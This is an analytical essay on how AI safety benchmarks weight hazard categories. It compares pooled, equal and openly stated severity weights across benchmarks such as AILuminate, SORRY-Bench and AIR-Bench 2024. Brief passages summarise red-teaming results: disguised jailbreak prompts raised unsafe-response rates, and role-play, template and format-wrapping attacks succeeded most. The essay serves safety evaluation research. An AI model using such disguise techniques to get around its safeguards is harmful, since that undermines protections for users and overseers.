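Most safety benchmarks include few or no harmless requests. A random sample of harmful requests would show how often those requests succeed, but finding the violation rate across all requests also requires multiplying by the share that are harmful. If 10% of harmful requests succeed and 2% of requests are harmful, 0.2% of all requests lead to a violation. The test also has to run the product people use. Hu and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, sent their prompts without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions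 to the model) and with content filtering switched off, so even a perfect sample of requests would not have shown how often customers received harmful responses.

Trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover four categories (hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm) and four levels of severity, and the paper states that the corpus does not estimate how common harm is in natural traffic. About 68% of the prompts are harmful, which would be extremely high for a typical chatbot's traffic. The 11.3% also combines 961 responses from GPT-5.1 with 289 from GPT-4, which answered different prompts, so it isn't the rate for either model.

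A prompt set written for coverage needs enough prompts of every kind, including rare ones, for testers to find out how a model handles each. Testers who want to estimate how often failures happen in use need a sample of traffic instead, because it keeps requests in their natural proportions, though it may contain almost none of some kinds.

The two can differ greatly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* gives the prevalence of four similar categories in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The table compares the shares and adds how often harmful prompts in Hu and colleagues' corpus drew a response harmful in the same category.

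| Category | Share of harmful prompts in the corpus | Share of the four categories in WildChat | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 39% | 2% | 7.3% |
| Violence | 27% | 11% | 8.3% |
| Sexual content | 22% | 86% | 24.9% |
| Self-harm | 12% | 1% | 11.3% |

The four rates average 11.9% when weighted by the corpus shares and 22.5% when weighted by the WildChat shares. The second figure is higher because sexual content is both the most common category in the WildChat conversations and the one where the models did worst. It is not a good estimate of real use either, because the two sources define their categories differently. Annotators also wrote the prompts within each category to span the levels of severity, whereas real requests may cluster at one end, and reweighting the categories does not correct for that.

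### What chat logs contain

Taking prompts from logs may not solve the problem, because researchers may have good reason to discard the natural proportions. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how 16 models word their refusals, and wanted both a full range of hazards and real requests from users. They took the requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations, and kept 19,829 English prompts that two automatic classifiers had both marked as unsafe. This pool was heavily concentrated in three of their 14 categories: hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation.

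A random draw of 200 prompts from the pool could have included very few on elections or intellectual property. Li and colleagues therefore started with a balanced core of 140 prompts, ten per category, taken from SORRY-Bench where possible. They then added 60 prompts from the logs, capping each category at 25 in total. The final set has 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 68 from the logs. Their published percentages imply 25 prompts each on sexual content and child sexual exploitation and 23 on hate. These three categories make up 37% of the set, compared with 21% if all 14 were the same size.

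This design suits a study of wording, since it includes requests as people phrase them without letting three topics dominate. But the pooled refusal rate of 77% is therefore neither an equal-weight average nor an estimate for the users in the logs. The mix could matter a good deal, because the models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of those for specialized advice. The three common categories, though, had average refusal rates between about 71% and 78%, fairly close to the overall figure, so giving them more weight would have changed it by only a few points.

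The pool is also an imperfect record of use. A prompt entered it only if both classifiers flagged it, so the concentration may partly reflect what those classifiers detect well. ALERT's prompts are less like ordinary traffic, although people wrote many of them too. Tedeschi and colleagues began with a dataset of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, whose proportions show what the attackers chose to try.

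### The reasons that benchmark builders give

Explicit defences of weighting categories by their share of prompts are hard to find. Tedeschi and colleagues give the formula without arguing for it. Some categories had few prompts after they filtered the attack dataset, so they used templates to bring each category up to at least 100. They say this minimum ensures adequate coverage, which doesn't justify weighting by prompt share.

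*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* comes closer to defending pooling. It describes its pooled score as a measure of overall accuracy "across dense data streams" and recommends the equal-weight score for tracking rare, critical threats. This is again the argument from real use, which holds only if the test data resemble the stream the filter will face.

The number of cases for each attack method in *SkillSafetyBench* reflects coverage by runnable cases. This again explains why the counts are unequal but doesn't justify the weights that result. The benchmark labels each of its 155 cases by the kind of safety failure and the method of attack. Each of the six kinds of failure has 25 to 27 cases, while the eight attack methods range from 42 cases for bias manipulation to four for data destruction.

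Balancing both labels at once would have forced the builders to write some strange cases. All 25 cases in which an agent trusts misleading context use bias manipulation or poisoning, while 21 of the 26 that compromise the software environment use malware or ransomware. Equal numbers of each combination would have required cases in which a malware attack leads an agent to believe a false document.

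The headline figure is the share of all cases in which the attack succeeded. For the nine systems tested, it differs from an equal-weight average over the six kinds of failure by at most about a third of a percentage point, so anyone interested in those failures can use either. The choice may matter more for attack methods, because bias manipulation and poisoning make up 46% of the cases and tend to succeed more often than the others. The headline figure would probably be lower if all eight methods had equal weight.

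### Why frequency is not expected harm

Expected harm depends on how often people make a request, how often the model complies and how much damage follows. A pooled rate, even from a perfect sample of real traffic, reflects only the first two because it counts every violation equally.

The WildChat figures show how much this can matter. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* multiplies each category's prevalence by the share of benchmark prompts that a model did not refuse. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the formula gives about 1 answered request about self-harm per 100,000 queries, 7 about hate, 153 about violence and extremism, and 901 about sexual content. (The paper prints values equivalent to 1,150 and 120 for the last two, which don't follow from its formula.)

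On these figures, sexual content makes up 85% of the total and self-harm about 0.1%. The two would contribute equally to expected harm if an answer about self-harm were roughly 800 times as damaging on average. The true ratio could be lower, or it could be higher if a few self-harm answers contribute to a death and most of the sexual content is consensual fiction. It can't be determined from the frequencies, yet a pooled rate treats both kinds of answer as equally damaging.

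Severity also varies within a category. Of the 141 harmful responses that Hu and colleagues found, 95 were low severity, 39 medium and 7 high. If a new model produced 48 low, 39 medium and 14 high, the pooled rate would fall from 11.3% to 8.1% while the number of high-severity responses doubled.

Random sampling makes the most serious hazards hard to measure. At the WildChat prevalence of 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 queries would contain about five on self-harm. If a model went from refusing all five to answering all five, its pooled rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points. A tester who wanted 100 self-harm queries would need to sample about 200,000. Requests for help with a biological weapon may be even rarer.

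## The case for giving every hazard category equal weight

A benchmark builder can test how a model handles rare but serious requests by writing the same number of prompts for every hazard, however seldom users ask about it. *SORRY-Bench* explicitly argues for this approach. Its builders had GPT-4 sort ten published sets of unsafe requests into 44 categories. Fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes appeared about three times as often as self-harm. Requests about crimes against animals and requests for people's private data were also scarce.

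The builders argue that a failure in a category with few prompts can do as much damage as a failure in one with many. If so, a score that gives fraud three times the weight of self-harm misrepresents the danger, and equal weights are the natural correction.

They assert this about severity without measuring it. The argument against weighting by prompt share hardly needs that claim, though, since nobody set the counts in most older datasets to reflect severity. The remaining argument for equal weight is that hazards should be treated alike when there is no reason to rank them. But the builders give a reason to rank some of them. They note that some people are happy for a model to give legal advice while others find it too risky, and they suggest that users disregard the categories they consider permissible, so the 44 categories do not matter equally to users who do this.

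To balance the set, the builders merged the ten datasets and removed duplicates and poor items. Many categories then had too few prompts, so they wrote new ones until each category had ten, for a total of 440. Only 26 of the 440 match an item in the older data exactly. The builders also wrote every prompt as a command, because a model may answer a question but refuse the same request phrased as a command, or the reverse.

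With ten prompts per category, one response changes a category's rate by ten percentage points but the overall rate by only 0.23, so the overall rate is much more stable than any single category's rate.

Categories with equal weight can also differ in how much they affect a ranking. Of the more than 50 models tested on SORRY-Bench, all but a handful refused most requests related to harassment, so that category does little to separate them. Most models answered requests for legal advice, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused. Each category has a weight of 1/44, so the legal advice category gives Gemini 1.5 Flash a lead of up to 2.3 points over a model that always answers.

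### Equal counts at MLCommons

MLCommons adopted equal counts after its trial version, in which 63% of the prompts were in the hate category. The official test set of *AILuminate* version 1.0 has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. Three suppliers wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts, and MLCommons required an even spread across hazards.

With equal counts, the pooled rate behind AILuminate's top-level grade is also the equal-weight average. If all K categories have the same number of prompts, each nₖ is N/K, so each prompt share nₖ/N is 1/K and

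pooled rate = Σₖ (1/K) × rₖ = equal-weight average

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts for each of twelve hazards, and a model breaks the rules on 10 prompts in each of eleven hazards and on 130 in the twelfth. The pooled rate is 240 of 12,000, or 2%. The mean of the twelve hazard rates, eleven of 1% and one of 13%, is also 2%. The two figures may no longer match if a tester drops more responses from some hazards than from others.

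Building a balanced set is better than reweighting an unbalanced one, because an equal-weight average is only as precise as its smallest categories allow. If the category rates are similar and the responses independent, the sampling variance of the average is proportional to

(1/K²) × Σₖ 1/nₖ

For a fixed total, this is smallest when all the nₖ are equal. With the prompt counts that Vidgen and colleagues published for the trial version, the 43,090 prompts would estimate an equal-weight average about as precisely as 18,900 prompts split evenly across the seven hazard categories. The extra hate prompts make the estimated hate rate very precise but don't improve the estimates for the other six categories.

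Equal weights still let a good result on one hazard offset a bad one on another, point for point. AILuminate grades a model "Good" if its violation rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system. If the reference rate were 2%, a model that broke the rules on 35% of the prompts about indiscriminate weapons and on no others would score 2.9% and be graded "Good" overall, though its separate grade for weapons would be far worse.

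Later versions appear to keep the design. MLCommons' benchmark page still lists twelve hazards and 12,000 official prompts per language, but it does not give a count for each hazard. The French version, which MLCommons released in 2025, also has over 24,000 prompts in twelve categories, the same total as the English official and practice sets together.

A newer MLCommons test does publish its counts by hazard. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse models do when someone disguises a harmful request to get past their safeguards. They chose 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards, 264 in all, and sent each one in plain and disguised forms. Across eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain prompts to 18.65% for the disguised ones. They left out the twelfth hazard, specialized advice, so each of the others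 has a weight of 9.1% instead of 8.3%.

### The taxonomy sets the weights

The main objection to equal weights is that they still depend on a hidden choice, which is how the builders divide hazards into categories. AILuminate has a single category for specialized advice, which covers elections, finance, health and law and would have a weight of 1/12, or 8.3%. If the builders had made each kind of advice its own category, there would be 15 categories, and advice would have 4/15 of the weight, or 26.7%.

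Splitting one of K categories into m parts raises its total weight from 1/K to m/(K + m − 1) and lowers the weight of every other category from 1/K to 1/(K + m − 1). Merging categories does the opposite.

Such a split can change a ranking. Suppose model X breaks the rules on 30% of advice prompts and 2% of prompts for each other hazard, while model Y breaks them on 5% of prompts for every hazard. With 12 categories, X averages 4.3% and ranks ahead of Y. If advice is split into four categories, each at 30%, X averages 9.5% and ranks behind Y. The models tie when advice has a weight of 3/28, or 10.7%, so splitting it into just two categories would also reverse the ranking.

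Pooling does not prevent this in a balanced benchmark, because a builder who adds a category also writes 1,000 prompts for it. The taxonomy therefore determines the prompt shares.

When every category gets equal weight, the weight of self-harm depends on how many categories the taxonomy has. The table shows the result for four taxonomies.

| Benchmark | Categories | Weight of self-harm |
|---|---|---|
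| MLCommons trial version | 7 | 14.3% |
| *AILuminate* | 12 | 8.3% |
| *SORRY-Bench* | 44 | 2.3% |
| *AIR-Bench 2024* | 314 | 1.0% |

The definitions differ somewhat (AILuminate's category includes suicide and disordered eating), but not enough to explain a range from 1% to 14%. In the trial version's unequal prompt set, suicide and self-harm had 4.2% of the prompts. That is almost twice the weight self-harm has in SORRY-Bench, whose builders balanced their data partly because self-harm was underrepresented in earlier datasets. Balancing corrected its weight relative to fraud, but self-harm is now one of 44 categories, and each added category slightly reduces its share.

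Even the finding that older datasets neglect self-harm depends partly on how the categories are drawn. SORRY-Bench treats fraud as one category, while an earlier benchmark it cites has a separate category for tax fraud. Dividing fraud into three equally common kinds would make each about as scarce as self-harm, even though the requests in the datasets would be the same.

The last row of the table is the most extreme case. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) takes its risk categories from government regulations and company policies and arranges them in a tree with four main branches and 314 lowest-level categories, which are distributed very unevenly.

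| Main branch | Lowest-level categories | Weight if all 314 count equally | Weight if the branches count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 38 | 12.1% | 25% |
| Content safety risks | 79 | 25.2% | 25% |
| Societal risks | 52 | 16.6% | 25% |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 145 | 46.2% | 25% |

Two subjects make up most of the fourth branch. Privacy has 72 categories because the taxonomy combines eight kinds of privacy violation with nine kinds of personal data. Discrimination has 60 because the taxonomy combines three kinds of discriminatory use with 20 protected characteristics. Giving all 314 categories equal weight would therefore give privacy 22.9% of the total, 24 times as much as self-harm, which has three categories.

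Inserting group names inflated the hate category of the MLCommons trial version in much the same way. Combining two lists multiplied the number of prompts, and an equal-weight average across categories would have removed the inflation. In AIR-Bench 2024, the combination multiplies the number of categories, so an equal-weight average across them keeps the inflation.

One could instead give each of the four branches a quarter of the weight and divide it equally among that branch's categories. Privacy would then fall from 22.9% to 12.4%, while self-harm would stay at about 1%, because its branch already has about a quarter of the categories. Both schemes are "equal weighting", so the term is ambiguous unless one specifies the level of the tree at which the weights are equal.

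### Whether anyone chose the categories as weights

A defender of equal weights can reply that people at least debate and publish their categories, whereas prompt counts often come from a script or a merger of old datasets. This reply has some merit. Each AILuminate hazard has a name and a written definition, so a reader can tell from the list alone that defamation counts as much as violent crime, and can object to that specific weighting.

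However, publication does not distinguish categories from prompt counts very well. Vidgen and colleagues also published the trial version's prompt counts, and a reader could calculate the weights from those. The reply depends on whether the people who debated the categories also debated their relative importance, and in the benchmarks here they mostly didn't.

AILuminate's working group chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, although most members were researchers and engineers. The paper lists as limitations the lack of a public comment period and the standard's adherence to American cultural norms. According to the paper, the taxonomy also had to be simple and understandable to win broad acceptance. Simplicity is a good reason to put four kinds of advice in one category, but it doesn't show that all four together matter exactly as much as defamation.

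SORRY-Bench's categories came from a smaller group with a more systematic procedure. SORRY-Bench started with the categories of earlier benchmarks and broke up vague ones such as "illegal activities". GPT-4 then sorted the old prompts into the new categories, and four of the benchmark's developers read every prompt that fitted nowhere and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one. They repeated this until all four agreed that nothing was missing. This is a sensible way to achieve coverage, but it may bring back some of the earlier benchmarks' imbalance, because the more prompts earlier teams had written on a subject, the more likely it was that one would fit nowhere and lead to a new category.

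AIR-Bench 2024 takes its categories from documents written for other purposes. A legislator who lists protected characteristics wants to leave nobody out, so the length of that list doesn't indicate whether discrimination matters more than self-harm.

Maple and colleagues come closest to the debate the defender has in mind, because they give a reason, which readers can accept or reject, for dropping specialized advice. Their reason is that the standard lets a model answer such questions fully if it adds a disclaimer, and someone deliberately trying to defeat a model's safeguards is already ignoring its disclaimers. That reasoning justifies a weight of zero for one hazard in this test, but it doesn't explain why the other eleven should count equally.

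The reply therefore supports equal weights as a guard against accidents in how people produce prompts, since adding 20,000 near-copies to a category cannot increase its weight. It doesn't show that equal weights reflect a considered judgement about harm. To make that judgement, the people drawing up the taxonomy would have to decide whether they accept the change in weight each time they split or merge categories, or assign weights separately, for instance by severity.

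### Weights inside a category

Equal weight for categories also leaves open what happens within each of them. If nₖⱼ of the nₖ prompts in category k belong to subgroup j, that subgroup's weight in the equal-weight average is

(1/K) × (nₖⱼ/nₖ)

When categories have equal weight, each kind of hazard within a category is still weighted by its share of that category's prompts. AILuminate's category for nonviolent crimes includes crimes against persons, financial crimes, property crimes, drug crimes, weapons crimes and cybercrime. If these six had equal numbers of prompts, cybercrime would have a weight of 1/72, or 1.4%, compared with 8.3% for defamation, which has its own category, and 17% for cybercrime in HarmBench. The rules AILuminate describes for its suppliers require an even spread over hazards and user types but set no quotas for kinds of crime, so the actual share of cybercrime depends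 on what the suppliers wrote.

User types matter for the same reason. Vidgen and colleagues explain that prompts in the trial version imitated typical, malicious and vulnerable users. However, the malicious user's hate prompts alone made up about 61% of the set.

Equal category weights would have reduced the influence of hate as a whole, but the rates for hate and child sexual exploitation would still have measured different mixtures of users, 97% malicious for hate and 65% for child sexual exploitation. A model that breaks the rules on 2% of malicious prompts and 0.4% of all others, whatever the hazard, would have a rate of 1.95% on hate and 1.44% on child sexual exploitation. The entire difference would come from the larger share of malicious users in the hate category, but a reader would conclude that the model handles hate worse.

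AILuminate largely removes this problem by balancing two user types within every hazard. One type asks for harmful content directly. The other knows a little about AI safety and might, for example, claim to be a safety researcher. Each hazard has about 500 prompts of each type, so every combination of hazard and user type has a weight of about 1/24. This makes the hazard rates comparable in this respect, but the even split is also a choice. A company whose users rarely try such tricks might care more about the direct requests.

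However many features a benchmark balances, another will always be left unbalanced. SORRY-Bench adds 20 rewritten versions of each of its 440 prompts, including slang, misspellings, appeals to logic, ciphers and translations, for 8,800 more prompts. Each category still has the same number of prompts, so the hazards remain balanced. But pooling all the versions would give the plain wording a weight of 1/21, the same as each language and cipher. Adding five more languages would shift weight towards translated requests in every category.

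In the jailbreak benchmark, the unsafe share also depends on how requests are disguised. Maple and colleagues report results for 11 attacks, each supplying roughly one eleventh of the responses under attack. Attacks that use role-play or fixed templates, and those that wrap a request in another format, succeeded most often. A selection with more of these attacks would probably have raised the unsafe share above 18.65% without changing any hazard's weight.

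### When the response belongs to another hazard

AILuminate assigns each violation to the prompt's category, even if the response contains a different kind of harm. In the paper's example, a response to a prompt about defamation defames nobody but helps someone commit a nonviolent crime, and it still counts against the model under defamation. A response can also fit two categories, as when it endorses violence against people of a particular race, which is both hate and violent crime.

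Under the standard, human annotators decide only whether a response is unacceptable under any category, not which one. This probably makes their job easier and their verdicts more consistent. AILuminate's defamation rate is therefore the share of defamation prompts that lead to a violation of any kind. So the equal weights apply to kinds of request, and the kinds of harm in the responses may occur in quite different proportions.

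Suppose 30 of the 1,000 defamation prompts lead to violations, and 20 of those responses help with nonviolent crimes. Counting those 20 under nonviolent crimes instead would lower the defamation rate from 3% to 1%. The overall rate would stay the same, because each violation would still count once among the 12,000 responses. The rate for nonviolent crimes would be harder to define, because some of its violations would come from outside its own 1,000 prompts. A tester could divide the number of responses that help with such crimes by 12,000, but the result would depend on how often prompts for the other eleven hazards produce such responses, and therefore on which other hazards the benchmark includes.

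MLCommons says it could improve its grading by analyzing which hazard each response actually contains, which would give developers a better idea of what their models produce. This would not settle the weights, because the benchmark's designers would still have to decide whether a response that is both hateful and violent counts once, counts twice or is divided between the two categories.

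## The case for weights chosen and stated openly

Benchmark designers can also decide directly how much each hazard should count, give their reasons and publish the weights. The argument for doing this is that a total score is useful only if readers know what it measures, and weighting hazards equally or by their share of the prompts often leaves that unclear.

The procedure is short. Before testing any model, the designers choose a weight wₖ for each hazard category, with the weights adding up to 1. They then measure each category's violation rate rₖ as usual, publish the weights and report

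weighted total = Σₖ wₖ × rₖ

Once the weights are set, prompt counts affect only how precise the total score is. It matters that the weights are set before anyone sees the results. In the earlier example of two models tested on hate and weapons, model A beat model B only if hate had more than 85.7% of the weight, so anyone who had seen the results could make B win by choosing 85%, or A by choosing 86%.

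### What the weights can stand for

Weights can represent how often users make each kind of request, how much damage a violation does, or the product of the two. Let qₖ be the share of harmful requests that belong to category k and dₖ the average damage from a violation there. The product weights are then

wₖ = qₖdₖ / Σⱼ qⱼdⱼ

and the weighted total is proportional to the expected harm per harmful request.

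Model A breaks the rules on 2% of hate prompts and 20% of weapons prompts, while model B breaks them on 5% of hate prompts and 2% of weapons prompts. Suppose users ask about hate 20 times as often as about weapons, and a weapons violation does 50 times as much damage as a hate violation.

| Weights represent | Weight of hate | Weight of weapons | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 95.2% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
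| Severity | 2.0% | 98.0% | 19.6% | 2.1% |
| Use × severity | 28.6% | 71.4% | 14.9% | 2.9% |

A company that wants to know how often its users will receive a violating response should use the first row, where A is better, and one that wants to limit harm should use the last, where B is better. With product weights, A would score better only if a weapons violation did less than about 3.3 times as much damage as a hate violation. People can debate that number, but a 90% weight that follows from the prompt counts isn't based on any judgment about harm that they could debate.

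*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper on the uneven reliability of AI systems, recommends a score of this form, with weights estimated from usage logs. Since different users need different weights, it suggests publishing a few versions, such as one each for consumer chat, office work and coding. Where errors are much more serious in some areas than in others, it advises weighting by the stakes as well.

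Outsiders will struggle to estimate use weights. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and only 0.057 to the real queries. The benchmarks could still resemble what attackers send, but the paper reports no known large public collection of real attack traffic that would settle this.

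Category weights also don't change the wording of prompts within each category. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which deals with coding tests, reweights individual prompts instead. It estimates how likely each prompt is in the existing benchmark and in the target set, and derives a weight from these estimates. In principle, a prompt twice as likely in the target set as in the benchmark counts double. But no weight can make up for a kind of request that the existing benchmark lacks, and the low similarity between safety benchmarks and real queries suggests this would often be a problem.

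### A method from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long used fixed weights to compare populations with different age structures. In direct standardisation, they choose a standard population with a fixed share in each age group, multiply each real population's age-specific rates by those shares, and add the results. Comparisons between Indigenous and other Australians, for example, need this adjustment. In a safety test, the hazard categories correspond to the age groups and the stated weights to the standard population's shares.

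The method works on the two releases whose pooled failure rate rose from 3.9% to 9.2% because the second test contained far more hate prompts. The old release failed on 12% of hate prompts and 3% of weapons prompts, and the new one failed on 10% and 2%. With standard weights of 30% for hate and 70% for weapons, the old release scores 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 3%, or 5.7%, and the new one scores 4.4%. Both scores use the same weights, so the mix effect is zero and the entire 1.3-point fall is a rate effect.

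A different standard would give a different fall, so a standardised rate is comparable only with others that use the same standard.

Health agencies have to decide how long to keep a standard population. Keeping it makes figures comparable over many years, while revising it keeps adjusted rates closer to the real ones as the population changes. They also choose between a national standard, which reflects the country's own age structure, and a world standard, which makes international comparisons easier. Benchmark maintainers face similar choices about weights. If they have kept each model's rate in every category, they can revise the weights and recalculate old scores.

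### Reweighting a judge's accuracy

Vidgen and colleagues did this kind of reweighting when they calculated the accuracy of LlamaGuard, the automated judge in MLCommons' trial benchmark. They weighted its safe and unsafe verdicts by their real shares (95.2% and 4.8%) instead of equally, which raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 85.1%. The annotators had checked equal numbers of the two verdicts. This was sensible because 1,320 responses drawn at random would have included only about 64 that LlamaGuard had marked unsafe.

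The same weights lower the estimated share of unsafe responses that LlamaGuard caught from 80% in the unweighted sample to about 17%. Annotators considered 88 of the 660 responses marked safe, or 13.3%, to be unsafe. If that share held for all the responses marked safe, the unsafe responses LlamaGuard missed would make up 12.7% of the full set. Those it correctly flagged would add another 2.6%, so about 15% of all responses would have been unsafe, roughly three times as many as LlamaGuard flagged.

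Under these weights, a judge that marked every response safe would have been 84.7% accurate. LlamaGuard's 85.1% is a reasonable estimate of how often it was right, but almost no evidence of how well it detects violations.

These estimates are rough because the weights correct for only one feature of the sample. The working group took at most ten flagged responses for each combination of model and hazard, and sampled unflagged responses the same way. Hate prompts therefore account for 130 of the 660 flagged responses in the sample, or 20%, but 63% of all responses. A full correction would also weight the sample by hazard and model, which requires knowing the judge's accuracy for each. Vidgen and colleagues considered the sample too small to estimate those accuracies.

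### What reweighting costs in precision

If the responses are independent, the sampling variance of a weighted total is

variance = Σₖ wₖ² × rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ

Each prompt counts most in a category with a large weight and few prompts. If K categories are weighted equally, each prompt in category k contributes 1/(K × nₖ) of the total, where nₖ is the number of prompts in that category. In the MLCommons trial version, equal weights would make a self-harm prompt count about 15 times as much as a hate prompt.

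When the violation rates are similar, the loss of precision can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = 1 / Σₖ (wₖ²/nₖ)

The effective sample size is the full 43,090 prompts when the weights are prompt shares. Equal weights reduce it to 18,900, which makes the standard error about 50% larger. Putting half the weight on weapons and dividing the rest equally among the other six hazards reduces the effective sample size to about 8,100.

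The loss of precision can be small in absolute terms. At the reference model's violation rates, the standard error is about 0.05 percentage points for the pooled rate and 0.08 for the equal-weight average. Sex-related crimes, which have the highest violation rate and only 2,050 prompts, account for about half the variance of the equal-weight average.

Designers who fix the weights before writing the prompts can avoid most of this loss by giving each category a share of the prompts equal to its weight. The pooled rate then equals the weighted total. If they expect the violation rates to differ a lot, they can improve precision further by making nₖ proportional to wₖ × √(rₖ(1 − rₖ)), which puts more prompts where the results vary most.

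All these figures assume independent responses, which is a poor assumption for prompts made from templates. The 43,090 prompts come from only 725 sentence fragments, an average of 59 prompts each. Two prompts from the same fragment may differ only in phrasing or in the group they name, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the other.

A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per fragment and ρ is the correlation between responses to prompts from the same fragment. Hate has 100 fragments with about 270 prompts each, and self-harm has 90 with about 20 each. If ρ were 0.05, the 27,250 hate prompts would provide as much information as about 1,870 independent prompts, and the 1,810 self-harm prompts as much as about 930. The hate prompts would then provide about twice as much information as the self-harm prompts, instead of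 15 times as much.

Equal weights could even be more precise than pooling. If ρ were 0.05 in every category, and each category's prompts came evenly from its fragments, the effective sample size would be about 8,400 for the equal-weight average and 4,300 for the pooled rate. Pooling does worse because it puts 63% of the weight on 100 hate fragments. The two methods are equally precise when ρ is about 0.01. MLCommons did not release the models' responses, so outsiders can't calculate ρ from the published data, but a correlation that low would be surprising for near-copies of a request.

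### Violations of unequal severity

Most tests count violations without measuring how bad each one is. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, of which 66 reported an attack success rate but only 21 reported a score for the degree of harm.

A Chinese benchmark shows how much such a count can leave out. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent four models 8,877 harmful queries disguised in various ways. They also recorded whether each unsafe response was of medium or high practical use to someone who wanted to act on it. The table gives averages over the four models, and its last column is the third divided by the second.

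| Risk category | Unsafe responses | Unsafe and actionable | Actionable share of unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 23.59% | 11.33% | 48% |
| Sexual and vulgar content | 23.03% | 11.68% | 51% |
| Violence and terrorism | 20.87% | 7.71% | 37% |
| Religious and cult-related content | 20.60% | 10.95% | 53% |
| Unethical content | 19.82% | 8.14% | 41% |
| Risks to minors | 18.58% | 12.12% | 65% |
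| Illegal activities | 18.27% | 13.28% | 73% |

The illegal activities category has the lowest rate of unsafe responses and the highest rate of actionable ones. A developer who looked only at the unsafe rates would probably work on this category last, even though the models most often give usable help there.

Weights based on actionability alone would be a poor substitute for weights based on harm, because actionability is only one part of severity. Prompts about violence and terrorism get actionable responses least often, but one useful answer about an attack may do more damage than many about petty crime.

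Severity also differs between models. Over the whole benchmark, including 538 undisguised queries, about 65% of Kimi-K2.5's unsafe responses were actionable, compared with 38% of Qwen3.5's. Fixed category weights would treat both models' violations in a category as equally serious, so testers have to grade individual responses to reflect the difference.

### How existing tests set severity weights

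Published severity weights are easier to find in specialised tests than in general hazard benchmarks. The *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on whether models write secure code, assigns a weight of 1 to medium-severity test cases, 2 to high-severity ones and 4 to critical ones. It also weights each testing scenario, and it reports a score with all weights set to 1 so readers can see what difference the weights make.

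Weights of 1, 2 and 4 are easy to remember, but they imply that a critical flaw is exactly as bad as four medium ones. Ratios like this can decide a comparison. In the earlier example based on figures from Hu and colleagues, the counts of low-, medium- and high-severity responses changed from 95, 39 and 7 to 48, 39 and 14. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the weighted total falls from 201 to 182, so the new model looks safer. It looks worse only if a high-severity response counts more than 6.7 times as much as a low-severity one.

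*SciHazard* (2026), on dangerous scientific requests, combines the severity of the request with a grade for the response. Its score is

S = H × R × (E + N)/8

where H is the severity of the request, from 1 to 5, and R is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. E and N, each from 1 to 4, measure how easily someone could carry out the answer and how much new risk it adds. The least useful answer to a request of severity 5 scores 1.25, while the most harmful answer to a request of severity 1 scores only 1.

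Several tests ask language models to rate severity. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images as well as text, has GPT-4o score the potential harm of each request from 0 to 10, where 1 to 3 means minor, reversible harm and 7 to 10 means lethal or catastrophic harm. When testers average these scores, a lethal harm counts between 2.3 times (7 against 3) and ten times (10 against 1) as much as a minor one. Few people would choose those ratios if asked directly.

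*CAPSafe* (2026), which tests AI agents that act in physical environments, averages the severity ratings of two language models. The models ranked the hazards very similarly (a correlation of 0.94), and human rankings agreed with the resulting levels in 93.3% of 30 sampled pairs. This is decent evidence that the order is right, but a weighted total also requires the right ratios, and agreement about which hazard is worse doesn't show how much worse it is.

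Changing severity weights can change which model looks safer, even if the order of the weights stays the same. *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) gives vague hints a weight of 1.2, partly unsafe answers 2.7 and fully unsafe answers 5.0, based on pilot tests, and claims that any weights in the right order would allow a meaningful comparison. But suppose one model gives 10 fully unsafe answers per 100 prompts and another gives 16 partly unsafe ones, with all other responses safe. The first scores 50 and the second 43.2, so the second looks safer. Raising the weight for partly unsafe answers to 4 keeps the order, but the second model then scores 64 and looks worse.

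The claim does hold in one case. Let U, P and D be the numbers of vague, partly unsafe and fully unsafe answers. The weighted count can be written as

w_U × (U + P + D) + (w_P − w_U) × (P + D) + (w_D − w_P) × D

All three coefficients are positive if the weights are in the right order. A model with lower D, P + D and U + P + D than another therefore scores better under any such weights. If it is lower on some of these and higher on others, the ranking can depend on the exact weights.

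*MedConsultBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, is the most serious attempt to base weights on evidence. It divides a consultation into stages and gives history-taking and inquiry 55% of the weight, diagnosis 20%, treatment 15% and follow-up 10%. It adjusted these weights using correlations with clinical outcomes and the share of adverse events caused by errors at each stage, though they also reflect the benchmark's stated emphasis on process. It also used data from model evaluations, so if the same models appear in the ranking, their results could have influenced the weights.

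MedConsultBench weights its scores but caps the total for any model that proposes even one treatment with a serious safety violation, so careful questioning can't make up for a dangerous prescription. A general safety benchmark could use such a cap for a few hazards and weights for the rest.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which scores risky language in medical advice, cautions that its hand-set weights represent "relative severity rather than calibrated estimates of harm". Safety benchmarks that publish weights could usefully include a similar warning.

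### Are stated weights arbitrary?

Nobody has measured how much worse it is to help with a weapon than to write a hateful joke, and reasonable people disagree. Critics can fairly say that stated weights would make one committee's opinion look scientific.

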